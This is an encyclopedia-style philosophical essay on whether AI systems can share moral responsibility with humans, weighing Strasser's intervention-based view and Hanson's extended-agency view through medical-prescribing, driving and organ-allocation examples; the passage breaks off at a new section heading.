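# Joint responsibility between humans and artificial agents, and the ability to intervene

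## What it means to share responsibility

In moral philosophy and the ethics of technology, the topic of joint responsibility between humans and artificial agents concerns whether a machine can bear part of the moral responsibility for harm that it and a person cause together. An artificial agent, in this debate, is a machine or program that selects its own actions to pursue a goal. Calling it an "agent" does not imply that it could deserve praise or blame.

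Suppose a doctor admits a patient to a hospital ward and opens the prescribing system, which has processed the patient's record and preselected one drug order. The same screen shows other drugs, and the doctor could deselect the first with a single click. The doctor glances at the order and confirms it, and a nurse gives the drug. The patient's kidneys cannot clear it from his blood, and he is seriously harmed. At the inquiry, someone says the system was partly responsible.

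The remark could mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of the word, adapting a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The speaker may mean that the ticked order was one of the causes of the harm, or that screening for kidney trouble was the system's job and it did the job badly. Legal liability is another possibility, although then the party who pays would have to be a person or an organisation, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Or the speaker may mean that the system itself deserves some of the blame, and that is the claim in dispute. (In practice people often say such things as shorthand for blaming whoever built or bought the software.)

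### Causing a harm and being to blame for it

An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it, whether or not it deserves praise or blame. For Porter and colleagues, the actor need not be the only cause or the most important one. Under their test, which comes from legal theory, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the ward, the set might contain the ticked order, the doctor's click, the nurse's injection and the state of the patient's kidneys. Without the tick, clicking "confirm" would have ordered nothing and the other conditions would not have sufficed, so the system was a cause. The state of the kidneys was also a cause by this test, which shows that being a cause is not enough to deserve blame.

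An agent is morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to praise or blame the agent for it, or to demand a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples of causal responsibility without moral responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome before developing the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one, has caused the explosion but may well not be to blame.

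Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires two conditions besides causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition concerns whether the person acted freely, with adequate control over what she did. The knowledge condition concerns whether she was aware of the right things. The four candidates for these are what she was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives open to her.

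The doctor meets the control condition easily, because nobody forced her to place the order and she could have refused it with a click. It is harder to say whether she meets the knowledge condition. She knew that she was ordering a drug and that she could order a different one, but she did not know that this drug would injure this patient. That kind of ignorance seems to excuse a person, except, most philosophers add, when it is the person's own fault. If the kidney results were one tab away and the hospital's rules required her to open that tab, her blame for not opening it extends to the harm that followed.

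Suppose instead that the doctor had read the results that morning but did not think of them when she pressed confirm. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires having the relevant belief consciously in mind while acting, which would give her at least a partial excuse. Others think a stored belief is enough, because a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy.

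Computers can weaken the knowledge condition for responsibility without limiting anyone's freedom to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a case from the 1980s involving the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for radiation treatment. One operator testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Because she tended to ignore them, she failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient.

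Whether a machine could satisfy either condition depends on what it takes to be a moral agent, an agent that people can properly praise or blame. Porter and colleagues report that the dominant view in philosophy is that AI systems are not moral agents.

Philosophers also disagree about whether moral responsibility is a single thing. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) argues that moral practice contains three distinct conceptions of it. The doctor's act is attributable to her if it expresses her character, so that "careless" fairly describes her and not just one click. She is answerable for the act if others can ask what reasons she thought justified it and can assess those reasons. She is accountable for it if she has flouted a demand that her relationship to the patient imposes, so that open resentment, a reprimand or some other sanction is appropriate.

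Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, accepts only answerability as a kind of responsibility. One example they disagree about is a husband who gives his wife the flowers she likes least on every anniversary. In a second version, he has a string of affairs. Shoemaker thinks the husband is answerable in the first version and accountable in the second. Smith thinks he is answerable in both, and that the affairs are just a more serious failing.

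The choice between these accounts affects what someone would have to show to claim that a machine is responsible. Smith observes that "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation, because nobody can be expected to justify her height. Likewise, if "Why did it tick that drug?" can only be a request to explain how the prescribing software works, then on Smith's account the system has no moral responsibility. Shoemaker's account could in principle allow it some. In his later work, according to a review of *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an agent may be responsible in one sense and not in another, and so be open to some responses but not others. He had unusual human agents in mind, though, and extending his account to software would need a separate argument.

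### Several parties, one outcome

Joint responsibility here means that two or more parties each bear some moral responsibility for the same outcome. It differs from the responsibility of a group as such. If the doctor and a pharmacist who also missed the error are both to blame, they are jointly responsible. If the hospital is to blame as an institution, beyond anything its staff did, the responsibility belongs to the group. Group responsibility of this kind is much more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* notes that almost all writers find collective responsibility intelligible as a sum of what individuals bear, but they disagree markedly about whether it can go beyond the members' contributions.

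Even the modest idea has had opponents, who hold that responsibility must always fall on a single agent. Blomberg and Hindriks (2020), in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, reply that several agents can plainly bring about one event and each be morally responsible for it. They also show that no common plan is necessary. In their example two robbers, who have never spoken, stake out the same bank. One wants the money behind the counter and the other wants the customers' valuables, and neither dares to go in alone. Each works out what the other intends, and they strike at the same moment. Both are responsible for the whole result, since each knew that his own part made the other's possible. This matters for machines. A critic cannot dismiss joint responsibility between a doctor and a prescribing system merely because the two formed no intention together. (A shared intention does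 affect the degree of blame, which Blomberg and Hindriks think is normally higher among partners than among people who merely exploit each other's moves.)

When two parties are both responsible for an outcome, their shares of responsibility need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose Anna and Ben each want the same man dead. They fire at the same time, and either bullet would have killed him. If Ben had not been there, Anna would have fired the same bullet with the same intention, the man would have died of it, and she would have been fully responsible. Ben's presence doesn't change what she did, what she knew or how free she was to stop, so it is no reason to reduce her share. The same reasoning applies to Ben. In percentages, their shares would total 200, so it is better not to treat responsibility as a fixed whole to be divided.

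The case is less clear if the man would have survived one bullet and died only because two hit him. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that each killer is still as responsible as a lone one. Others think Anna's share is now smaller, because her shot was only part of the cause. But even their reasoning doesn't depend on Ben's guilt, since Anna's contribution would be the same if the second bullet had come from a rifle that fell off a shelf and went off by accident. If anything lowers her share, it is how her own act is linked to the death.

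The same substitution can be made in the ward case by supposing that the doctor signed a paper form on which a printing error had left the wrong drug ticked. Nobody would blame the form, yet if she had the same information and the same freedom to refuse, she is exactly as much to blame as she was with the software. Blaming the software would therefore not reduce her blame. Her own circumstances still can. If the hospital had assured its staff that every pre-selected order had passed a kidney check, she had less reason to look, and her failure to do so is easier to forgive, even if the software deserves no blame.

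Compensation has a fixed total, at least on the usual assumption that the payments together should match the victim's loss. This is probably one reason people picture responsibility as a whole to be divided. In *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, Strasser (2021) says it is unclear whether responsibility can be divided up like a pizza, but she also asks how far reduced human responsibility might justify a larger share for the machine. If shares of responsibility have no fixed total, excusing a person does not by itself increase anyone else's share, and an argument for the machine's share has to start from facts about the machine.

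### The responsibility gap

One reason to look for another bearer of responsibility does not depend on shares adding up. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only to the extent that they can control it and foresee its behaviour. Neither the producer nor the user of a system that learns, such as one built on neural networks, can predict what it will do later. According to Strasser, Matthias concludes that neither can be held fully responsible and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge the gap.

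The case of the doctor, as first described, contains no such gap, because the kidney results were available to check. A gap would arise if the system had learned from years of past prescriptions and arrived at a pattern its makers could not have foreseen, and if the patient's kidney disease were missing from the record. Neither the doctor nor anyone else on the ward would then have had a reason to doubt the order. Everyone would have a good excuse, but the patient would still have been harmed by something that looks very much like a decision.

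The term "responsibility gap" is often also used for a different problem. After the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three, investigators found software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. They concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an example of the "problem of many hands". Many of the people involved could have acted differently, so there is responsibility in such a case, even if it is hard to assign. In Matthias's gap, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, so a more thorough inquiry would not help.

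Some philosophers accept the gap and compare such harms to accidents of nature, for which nobody is to blame. Others look for stricter duties that makers and users could have met earlier, such as a duty not to deploy what they cannot predict. Strasser explores the possibility that an artificial agent might itself hold a share of the responsibility and so help to fill the gap. This idea is appealing because the machine made the selection that no person foresaw. Discomfort with the gap is a reason to examine whether machines can be responsible, but it is not evidence that they are.

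### Nudges and the two disputed steps

Any influence the system had in the ward went through the doctor's choice, since it could not give the drug and did not compel her to order it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term "nudge" for this kind of influence in their book *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level and cake on a low shelf, but not when it takes the cake off the menu or doubles its price.

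A pre-ticked box is a default, a familiar type of nudge that takes effect unless someone changes it. The doctor can still see her other options and choose one with a click. Hiding the alternatives or showing her a false kidney result would also steer her, but Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge does not cover narrowing her options or deceiving her. The difference matters for blame because deception directly undermines the knowledge condition, and hiding the alternatives undermines control. A plain default leaves her free to refuse and tells her nothing false, but it may still make the harmful order more likely.

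Positions on whether the system can be jointly responsible with the doctor differ on two questions. The first is whether each party must have been able to intervene, that is, to affect the outcome while it could still be changed. Strasser holds that shared moral responsibility requires both partners to have been able to intervene to some extent. The second question is whether nudging counts as intervening, a possibility Strasser raises but does not work out. If it does, a system that can only tick a box in advance might meet Strasser's condition even though the doctor has the last word. If it does not, the system is only a cause of the harm, like the misprinted form. Someone who rejects the condition will need other grounds for deciding whether the system shares responsibility, and someone who holds that only moral agents can be responsible will first need to know whether the system is one.

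## The view that partners who can both intervene share responsibility

Strasser's argument that a machine can share moral responsibility with a person runs as follows:

1. Some interactions between people and machines are social interactions and not tool use.
2. Some of the artificial agents in these interactions have minimal moral agency, a weaker form of the moral agency that adult humans have.
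3. Partners share moral responsibility for an outcome only if each of them could to some extent intervene.
4. In some social interactions between a person and a machine, both of them could.
5. When partners share responsibility, the one who is better able to anticipate and control what happens bears the larger share.
6. The machine is sometimes the better of the two at this.

If all of this is right, a machine could bear part of the moral responsibility for some harms, and in some of those cases more than the person does.

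On this view, the ability to intervene is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. Guide dogs learn to disobey an order to walk on when a car is coming, so a guide dog can prevent an accident that its owner is about to cause. If it fails to stop, nobody thinks it deserves moral blame. Strasser can agree, because she thinks animals can be social agents without being moral agents. She adds that even a moral agent may have an excuse. On her account, then, a machine that could have intervened is responsible only if it was also a partner, had at least minimal moral agency and had no excuse.

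Strasser assumes without argument that some machines have minimal moral agency. She relies on philosophers who treat moral agency as a matter of degree and do not require consciousness for its lower levels. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, for instance, use interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria. Strasser thinks machines are unlikely ever to have consciousness or emotions, so her conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that some machines can have minimal moral agency without them.

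Strasser argues that some interactions with machines are social. On her account, a machine partner needs some agency and enough social ability to exchange social information with a person and influence the outcome. Researchers already use artificial agents in experiments on human social behaviour, and she argues that they could learn nothing from these experiments if interactions with machines had nothing in common with interactions between people. She also points out that people have changed their minds before about who counts as a social agent, including about women, children and animals.

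Neither reason is very strong. An experiment in which people respond to an avatar as they would to a person is evidence about the people. The avatar may have no social abilities, just as a flight simulator can teach pilots a lot without being able to fly. The historical point is that earlier generations wrongly left some beings out, which is a reason to keep an open mind about machines but not to include them.

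### Abilities and roles

To determine each partner's share of responsibility, Strasser starts from how people judge one another and finds two kinds of criteria. What she calls interaction-related criteria concern each partner's ability to anticipate what the other will do, foresee the consequences, choose among several actions and step in when something goes wrong. The more developed these abilities are, the more influence the partner has on the outcome and the larger its share. The other criteria come from socially constructed responsibility relationships, such as those between parent and child or between manager and employee. These relationships determine in advance who bears more responsibility, and the law recognises some of them.

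When an adult and a child do something together, judging responsibility by ability and judging it by relationship usually give the same result. If a father and his eight-year-old daughter light a campfire in dry woodland and the fire spreads, he bears more of the responsibility by either standard. He knew more about fire and could have chosen a safer spot, and he is also her parent. But if they are on holiday abroad and only the daughter can read the sign that forbids fires, she has an ability that he lacks. Strasser thinks the relationship should carry more weight in cases like this.

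Her other example is a driving lesson in which the instructor takes over when a situation is too much for the learner. The instructor bears more of the responsibility because she is the better driver and because she is the teacher. Strasser then replaces the instructor with a driving assistance system that does the same job, a case she admitted in 2021 was fictional. If responsibility is judged by abilities, the system should bear more of it than the learner, as the instructor did. But under existing social relationships only people can be responsible, so either a human being is blamed or there is a responsibility gap.

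Here Strasser leans towards giving priority to abilities, although in the case of the child she gave it to the relationship. She treats the cases differently because the relationship between parents and children reflects a real difference in what they can do, whereas the convention that only humans answer for machines treats every machine as a tool, however much it contributes. She suspects that this is a design flaw in the convention, and accepts that joint responsibility with machines will be defensible only if society revises the convention to distinguish artificial partners from tools. She therefore argues for changing how people assign responsibility, and does not claim that present practice already supports joint responsibility with machines.

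The driving lesson probably doesn't support such a change. An instructor has agreed to look after the learner, which gives her responsibilities that skill alone would not. A strong swimmer on holiday may be as able to save someone as the lifeguard on duty, but if neither goes in, the lifeguard is more to blame. The assistance system could match the instructor's skill with the brakes without having agreed to anything. One could reply that installing the system in the instructor's place gives it her role, but people normally take on such roles by accepting them, and it isn't clear what would count as acceptance by a car.

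Strasser does not want to excuse users either. Even if a person's share of responsibility is smaller during the interaction, she may have had an earlier duty to be wary of the machine and to learn how to deal with it. Strasser thinks such considerations might even justify restricting the production of certain systems, such as killing drones.

### Vehicles in, on and out of the loop

The requirement that both partners can intervene excludes many machines. Strasser illustrates this with three kinds of vehicle, citing Janina Loh's 2019 book on robot ethics for the terms.

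Strasser classes driving an in-the-loop vehicle as tool use. The driver has complete control, as in an ordinary car. If the brakes fail and the car crashes, the car is causally responsible, but it cannot share the blame because it has no agency.

A person can do nothing to control an out-of-the-loop vehicle after starting it. In a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or brake, for example, the passenger only enters an address, which is too small a contribution for the ride to count as a social interaction. Strasser adds that a person could still be responsible for starting the vehicle if doing so was serious misconduct. An example might be sending the taxi down a street closed for a parade.

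An on-the-loop vehicle has some autonomy while a person supervises it and can take over. If the car is heading for a cyclist, either the system or the driver could brake. Because both can still affect the outcome, Strasser thinks this is the only case in which it makes sense to ask how they share responsibility for it.

Sharing responsibility in this way could fill at most part of the responsibility gap. The worry about a gap is greatest for out-of-the-loop machines, which nobody can control once they are running. Strasser's argument gives no reason to hold such a machine responsible, because it has no partner in the interaction to share responsibility with.

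### Why route advice counts as tool use

People who get lost often blame Google Maps, but Strasser does not take this as evidence of joint responsibility. The driver makes the final decision about whether to follow the route, and the app has no obvious way to intervene. The app can be a cause of the wrong turn, but only its makers and its user are candidates for blame.

She separates two ways in which the trip can go wrong. If the driver ignores good directions, she is entirely responsible, because the app never had a chance to influence the outcome. If she follows bad directions, people tend to blame the producer. (When the trip goes well, Strasser remarks, drivers usually take the credit themselves.)

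A harder case is a driver who decides before setting out to take the app's advice seriously because it has better information about the roads than she does. The advice then contributes to what happens, and Strasser places this somewhere between tool use and social interaction. But the app has this influence only because of the driver's earlier decision, so Strasser concludes that expert systems are not a good example of the partnership she has in mind. By the same reasoning, the prescribing system in the hospital ward would be a tool, unless ticking a box in advance counts as intervening, as Strasser's remark about nudging suggests it might.

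Having the final say can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a passenger is reading the map and carelessly sends the driver the wrong way down a one-way street. The driver could have refused to turn, but the passenger is still partly to blame for the crash. Among people, giving advice can be enough to share responsibility, so something else must distinguish the passenger from the app. The difference may be that the passenger could see the oncoming traffic and shout, which would fit Strasser's condition. Or it may simply be that the passenger is a moral agent, in which case the condition doesn't explain this example.

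### When the machine bears the larger share

Strasser considers whether an artificial partner should, like a child, bear only a small share of responsibility, citing Sven Nyholm's work on robots and agency, and rejects the comparison. Children bear less responsibility because they are often bad at predicting what their partner will do and what will result. In an on-the-loop car, the human may be the one with these weaknesses. The system can process and store more data in less time, and the driver may react too slowly to intervene effectively. The driver often cannot predict the system either, since even its makers may not understand how a trained neural network arrives at its output. The interaction-related criteria therefore put the driver, rather than the machine, in the child's position. Strasser concludes that the more machines surpass people in these respects, the more morally responsible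 they can become.

One might object that a machine should bear less responsibility than a full moral agent, because it has to meet only weaker conditions to count as a moral agent. Strasser answers that its lesser moral agency can't be the only thing that matters if the machine is superior in other relevant ways. She does not say how to weigh that lesser agency against the machine's greater control.

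Strasser's conclusion combines a claim about the driver with a claim about the machine, and the evidence for the first is much better. If a driver had no way of knowing that her car would swerve, that is a good reason to blame her less, but not to blame the car more, because shares of responsibility have no fixed total. Blaming the car has to be justified by its own abilities, and speed and memory seem to be the wrong ones. An airbag controller reacts far faster than any driver, but nobody thinks this makes it a candidate for blame. Strasser could reply that an airbag is not a partner, but then speed matters only if something else already makes the machine capable of bearing responsibility. Even then, we would want to know whether the machine could foresee that somebody would be hurt, and processing a lot of data quickly doesn't guarantee that.

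The condition that both partners can intervene also limits how much the machine's advantage can increase its share of responsibility. If a driver is slower than the car but still able to act, her disadvantage increases the car's share relative to hers. But suppose a pedestrian steps out when a crash is one second away, and the driver needs a second and a half to react. Her brake pedal works, but she has no time to use it, so the two no longer meet the condition for sharing, and the car has no joint responsibility either. It would be odd if a slightly slower reaction from the driver could reduce the car's share from its largest to nothing.

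Strasser could avoid this by looking at the whole journey, since the driver could have taken over a minute earlier. She requires only that both partners can intervene "to a certain extent", which leaves open whether they must be able to do so at the moment when intervention is needed.

### Sanctions and the end of the interaction

Strasser raises two objections to her own view. When people hold someone responsible, they usually think some sanction or punishment could be justified. A machine cannot suffer, so it is unclear what punishing one would mean. Robert Sparrow made this point about military robots in 2007. Strasser considers whether responsibility could do without such consequences, but she worries that calling a machine responsible would then mean very little.

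As a temporary solution, she suggests that artificial agents should have some sort of liability insurance, which would pay for the damage when they are responsible for it. This would help the victims and might be good policy, but it does little to answer the objection. Insurance also covers hail damage, and that doesn't mean the weather is to blame. An owner or a manufacturer would pay the premiums, so the machine would lose nothing when the insurer paid out.

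The seriousness of the objection depends on what moral responsibility involves. The objection applies most directly to accountability in Shoemaker's sense. It applies less to answerability in Smith's sense, because one can ask people to justify themselves without punishing them. But to be answerable, a machine would have to be able to have reasons and defend them, and insurance has no bearing on whether it can.

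Strasser's other objection is that a machine seems to be a social agent only while the interaction lasts. When the interaction ends, and certainly when somebody switches the machine off, it seems to turn back into a tool. People remain social agents between interactions. They can understand how a single encounter fits into a wider context, and their responsibility extends beyond that encounter. For example, a driver who has hit a cyclist can visit him in hospital a week later, explain herself and apologise.

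This may be the more damaging objection, because people usually assign blame after the event. By the time of an inquiry into the crash, the assistance system is no longer anybody's partner. If it has become a tool again, investigators have nobody to address on the machine's side, even if the system was a partner while the car was moving. Strasser leaves the problem to future research, and insurance does not solve it.

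### Asymmetric joint action

Most of Strasser's other work on the subject concerns the first step of the argument, that machines can be social partners. Philosophers often take joint action, such as two people cooking a meal together, as the standard example of social interaction. Demanding accounts like Michael Bratman's require the participants to share an intention, respond to each other and have common knowledge of what they are doing. *From tools to social agents* (Strasser, 2020) proposes weaker conditions, under which partners with very unequal abilities can still act jointly, as adults and young children seem to do all the time. Strasser calls such cases asymmetric joint actions and thinks some interactions with machines could be among them.

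Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, sets out the conditions in more detail. The machine needs minimal agency, and the partners need to coordinate. Coordination involves anticipating what the other will do next, exchanging social information and having some sense of commitment. In the most minimal case, only the human has this sense of commitment.

This makes it easier to call a machine a partner but harder to blame it. If two people agree to carry a piano downstairs and one lets go to answer his phone, the other can complain that he broke a commitment. When only the human feels committed, she may feel let down by the machine, but it has not broken a commitment.

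Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, defend the weaker conditions against two views that would exclude machines from joint action. Donald Davidson held that nobody can act intentionally without a large web of connected beliefs. Even to intend to pour a cup of coffee, a person must believe that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals take part in joint actions without any such web, and that children acquire these capacities gradually. John Searle held that mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion. They reply that living things may be only one way of realising agency. Evidence from developmental psychology supports the reply to Davidson, but infants and animals are alive and have feelings, so it can't show that a partner could do without life or feelings.

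Strasser and Wilby then ask how people should understand a machine partner. Daniel Dennett distinguished between predicting a thing's behaviour from its design, as one does with an alarm clock, and predicting it by attributing beliefs and desires to it, as one does with people. Strasser and Wilby argue for a stance between these two, which they call the AI-stance. A person who takes it treats the machine as fully rational in choosing means, and perhaps much better at this than she is, but as unable to assess or reconsider ends. A self-driving car may choose an excellent route to the airport, but the goal of getting there comes from its maker or its user.

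Strasser and Wilby suggest that the AI-stance could deal with both of Strasser's objections. It allows people to assign a machine some moral responsibility within a limited domain without having to regard it as a fit subject for punishment or as a social agent after the interaction ends. This describes the position that anyone sharing responsibility with machines would have to take, but it doesn't explain why responsibility that ends with the interaction, and that nobody can act on afterwards, should still count as moral responsibility. Strasser and Wilby again recommend research into liability insurance.

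The AI-stance also creates a new difficulty for blaming the machine. Much of moral blame is about ends, as when we blame someone for caring too little about a stranger's safety or too much about arriving on time. If the machine cannot weigh such things, a complaint about its priorities is a complaint about whoever set them. The machine can then be faulted only for choosing poor means to a goal that somebody gave it, which sounds more like a malfunction than a moral failing.

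In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) extend the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They suggest that conversations with such systems may be neither mere tool use nor properly social, and they discuss the possibility that future models could be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions. The word "junior" fits rather awkwardly with the 2021 claim that a machine can be in the position of the adult. The two are compatible if a machine can have a lower social standing than its partner and still control more of what happens, but it would then be hard to say whether standing or control should determine its share of responsibility.

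Franda and Sansò (2025), in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, reply to this work on quasi-sociality but do not discuss responsibility. They accept the idea for young children and animals, whose emotions help them connect with others despite their limited cognitive abilities. Artificial systems have no emotions, so Franda and Sansò propose to regard them as non-social agents, which can act with a purpose but cannot enter into genuine social relations.

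If they are right, the first premise of Strasser's argument is false, though she may be able to give it up. The two bank robbers described by Blomberg and Hindriks were jointly responsible without having any relationship. A machine with no social relations could in principle share responsibility in the same way, provided it was a moral agent.

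## The view that the human and the machine are responsible as one whole

In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009) argues that responsibility belongs to the whole that people form with the things they use. He never holds a machine responsible by itself, so he does not need to show that machines are moral agents.

Hanson starts from a premise that few people would dispute: moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out. A student who looks up a book in a library's online catalogue couldn't do it without the database, the hardware and the software, although most people would say that the student did it. Hanson reasons that if an action needs both human and nonhuman participants, the subject that performs it must include all of them. He calls this subject an extended agency and concludes that it is responsible for the acts it performs.

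His main example is Eurotransplant, whose computers rank patients in several European countries for donated organs. The ranking takes into account compatibility, age, waiting time, the distance between donor and recipient, and a balance among the countries. People generally think this works better than the earlier procedures, which relied entirely on human judgement. Hanson holds that the programmers, users, databases and machines produce the ranking together and are responsible for it as one whole.

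Hanson applies the same reasoning to simple tools. He finds the slogan "guns don't kill people; people kill people" absurd, because a person with a gun is a far greater threat than the same person without one. Having the gun changes what the person can do. Following other writers, Hanson concludes that it also makes the person a different subject, so he regards the killer as the person-with-a-gun.

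Hanson argues that treating the subject as a single human being is a convention, only a few centuries old and mostly Western. In family feuds, one side would take revenge on any member of the offender's clan. The Sioux healer Black Elk said that he cured nobody himself and was only a hole through which a power from outside could come. These examples show that people have drawn the boundaries of the subject in different places, which makes Hanson's proposal at least conceivable but doesn't show that his boundary is the right one. Unlike a database, a clan also consists entirely of people who can answer for what it does.

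By "joint responsibility", Hanson means that only the whole formed by the human and the machine is responsible. He says explicitly that nonhuman things are not responsible in their own right. The doctor and the prescribing system in the hospital ward would therefore not each have a share of the responsibility, and neither would need its own ability to intervene. This makes his view much broader than Strasser's, since even a driverless taxi and its passenger, or a doctor and a misprinted paper form, could be a responsible whole.

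### Desert, awareness and freedom

One objection is that nobody punishes or rewards tools. Hanson replies that people consider punishment only after they have settled who is responsible, as in murder trials where the jury decides on guilt before the penalty. He adds that people give treats to laboratory rats and scold their pets without thinking the animals are morally responsible, so rewards and punishments are a poor guide to responsibility.

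The order of the two decisions doesn't make desert irrelevant, though. Judges decide who won a race before anyone hands over the medal, but winning partly means being due the medal. And the example of the rats shows only that sanctions can occur without responsibility, which doesn't answer the objection that responsibility makes little sense where no sanction could ever be deserved.

Hanson also argues that some punishments are aimed at a whole. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, or a parent takes away a toy that a child has been misusing, the punishment breaks up the offending combination. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, calls this a valuable insight but points out that only the human part suffers from the separation. Driving bans support his point. A banned driver may not drive any car, while anyone with a licence may drive hers, so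 the ban seems to punish her and not the pair.

A harder objection is that a machine has no awareness of consequences and no freedom to act otherwise. Hanson discusses a murder in which one man provokes the victim into chasing him into the street and another runs the victim down with a car. He agrees that the car neither knew nor chose anything and that responsibility requires awareness and freedom, but he thinks the two men meet these conditions on behalf of the whole. He adds another condition, that the deed must have been done. Without the car there would have been no killing, and without a killing nobody could be responsible for one, so he concludes that the responsibility lies with the men and the car together. In the same way, if one person climbs down a well to reach a toddler and another pulls them both up with a rope, the rope is part of what is responsible for the rescue.

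This doesn't follow, because even if responsibility requires a deed, the things needed to do the deed need not all be responsible. A diner owes money for a meal only if somebody cooked it, and perhaps nobody could have cooked it without a stove, but the stove is not part of the debtor.

Hanson's concession about awareness also limits how far his view can close the responsibility gap. If awareness has to come from the human parts, then when the people could not have foreseen a harm, the whole is not responsible for it either. If nobody on the ward had any reason to doubt the order, treating the doctor and the software as one subject does not supply the missing knowledge. Yet Hanson says that when a system has learned to act in ways its programmers did not foresee, the only recourse is to hold the whole responsible. The two claims are hard to reconcile. He could reply that people who use learning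 systems know in general that the systems may go wrong, but that would already be a reason to blame the people.

### Giere's objection

Hanson first made the argument in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), where he treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), the philosopher Ronald Giere replied that being causally necessary to a whole that produces a morally important outcome is not enough to make an object morally responsible. He thought this was true even under consequentialism, which judges actions by their results.

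Taken literally, the objection does not apply to the 2009 version, because Hanson there assigns responsibility to the whole and not to the car. But he still relies on causal necessity to explain why the car belongs to the whole. In *Which Came First, the Doer or the Deed?* (2014), he defines the doer as whatever combination of human and nonhuman entities is necessary to accomplish the deed. By that definition, the murdered man is part of the subject that murdered him, because the killers could not have run him over without him. In Hanson's story, he even ran into the street himself. Hanson allows us to ignore things that make almost no difference, such as the model of the car, or that are always present, such as gravity, but the victim fits neither exception. To exclude the victim, Hanson would have to say that a victim undergoes the act and does not perform it, which is surely right. But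 then performing an act takes more than being necessary for it, and he still has to show that the car performs anything.

Hanson has two further replies to critics who say that a machine's responsibility is merely causal. One is that the contributions of people and machines can become impossible to separate. He describes Tierra, a computer simulation of evolution that began with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasitic programs evolved, some of their hosts developed immunity, and new parasites got past it. The biologist who wrote Tierra could not predict any of this. If Eurotransplant's software learned in a similar way, Hanson thinks, nobody could work out which part of the whole had done what. He admits that critics may call this a merely practical problem, but he says we also hold a person responsible as an undifferentiated whole, although her genes, childhood, training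 and momentary impulses all contribute to what she does.

The comparison leaves out why we treat people this way, which is that a person can reflect on the influences that have shaped her and answer for what she does. Having causes that are hard to separate is not enough, because the same is true of an avalanche, and nobody holds the mountain responsible. If Eurotransplant can reflect and answer for its actions, it does so through its staff.

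Hanson's other reply concerns degrees of responsibility. A girl learns to ride a bicycle, later learns to drive, and finally becomes President of the United States, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously, but she is the same woman and should be equally careful in every role. Hanson infers that the subject must have changed, from a girl with a bicycle to a woman with a nuclear arsenal. A simpler explanation is that she could now hurt more people. Someone carrying a tray of acid through a crowded room has a heavier responsibility than someone carrying water for the same reason, and we can explain this without treating the acid as part of the person. Giere's objection therefore also applies to the later version of the argument.

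### Technology that shapes the decision

Hanson looks at what it takes to carry out an act, while the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek looks at how people come to decide on one. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, examines the scans routinely available to pregnant women in the Netherlands. At 11 weeks a fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby and seems separate from its mother's body. This encourages the parents to see it as a person. The scan also measures the thickness of the fetus's neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, which makes the fetus a possible patient and puts the parents in the position of deciding about its life, so that even refusing the scan becomes a choice. Verbeek concludes that moral intentions are always properties of "human-technology associations"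 and never come from a human being alone.

Heersmink objects that the parents make the decision and the scanner only informs it. He accepts that a person and a tool can form one agent, but only if they are so closely integrated that the person acts through the tool without thinking about it, as a blind man does with his cane. Even then he holds only the person responsible. He warns that without some such limit, moral agency would spread to far too many objects. Philip Brey (2014) is also willing to attribute agency to a combination of people and artefacts, but denies that the artefacts themselves have any. He prefers to study the moral roles that artefacts play in larger networks without calling them moral agents.

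Verbeek makes a good case that the scan changes what parents know, what they feel and which choices they face. But philosophers already consider these changes when they ask whether a person had enough knowledge and control to be responsible. If the enlarged image misleads a couple, that may be a reason to judge their decision more gently and to ask the designers why the image looks as it does, but it gives us no reason to ask the scanner for a justification.

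### Machines as members of a group

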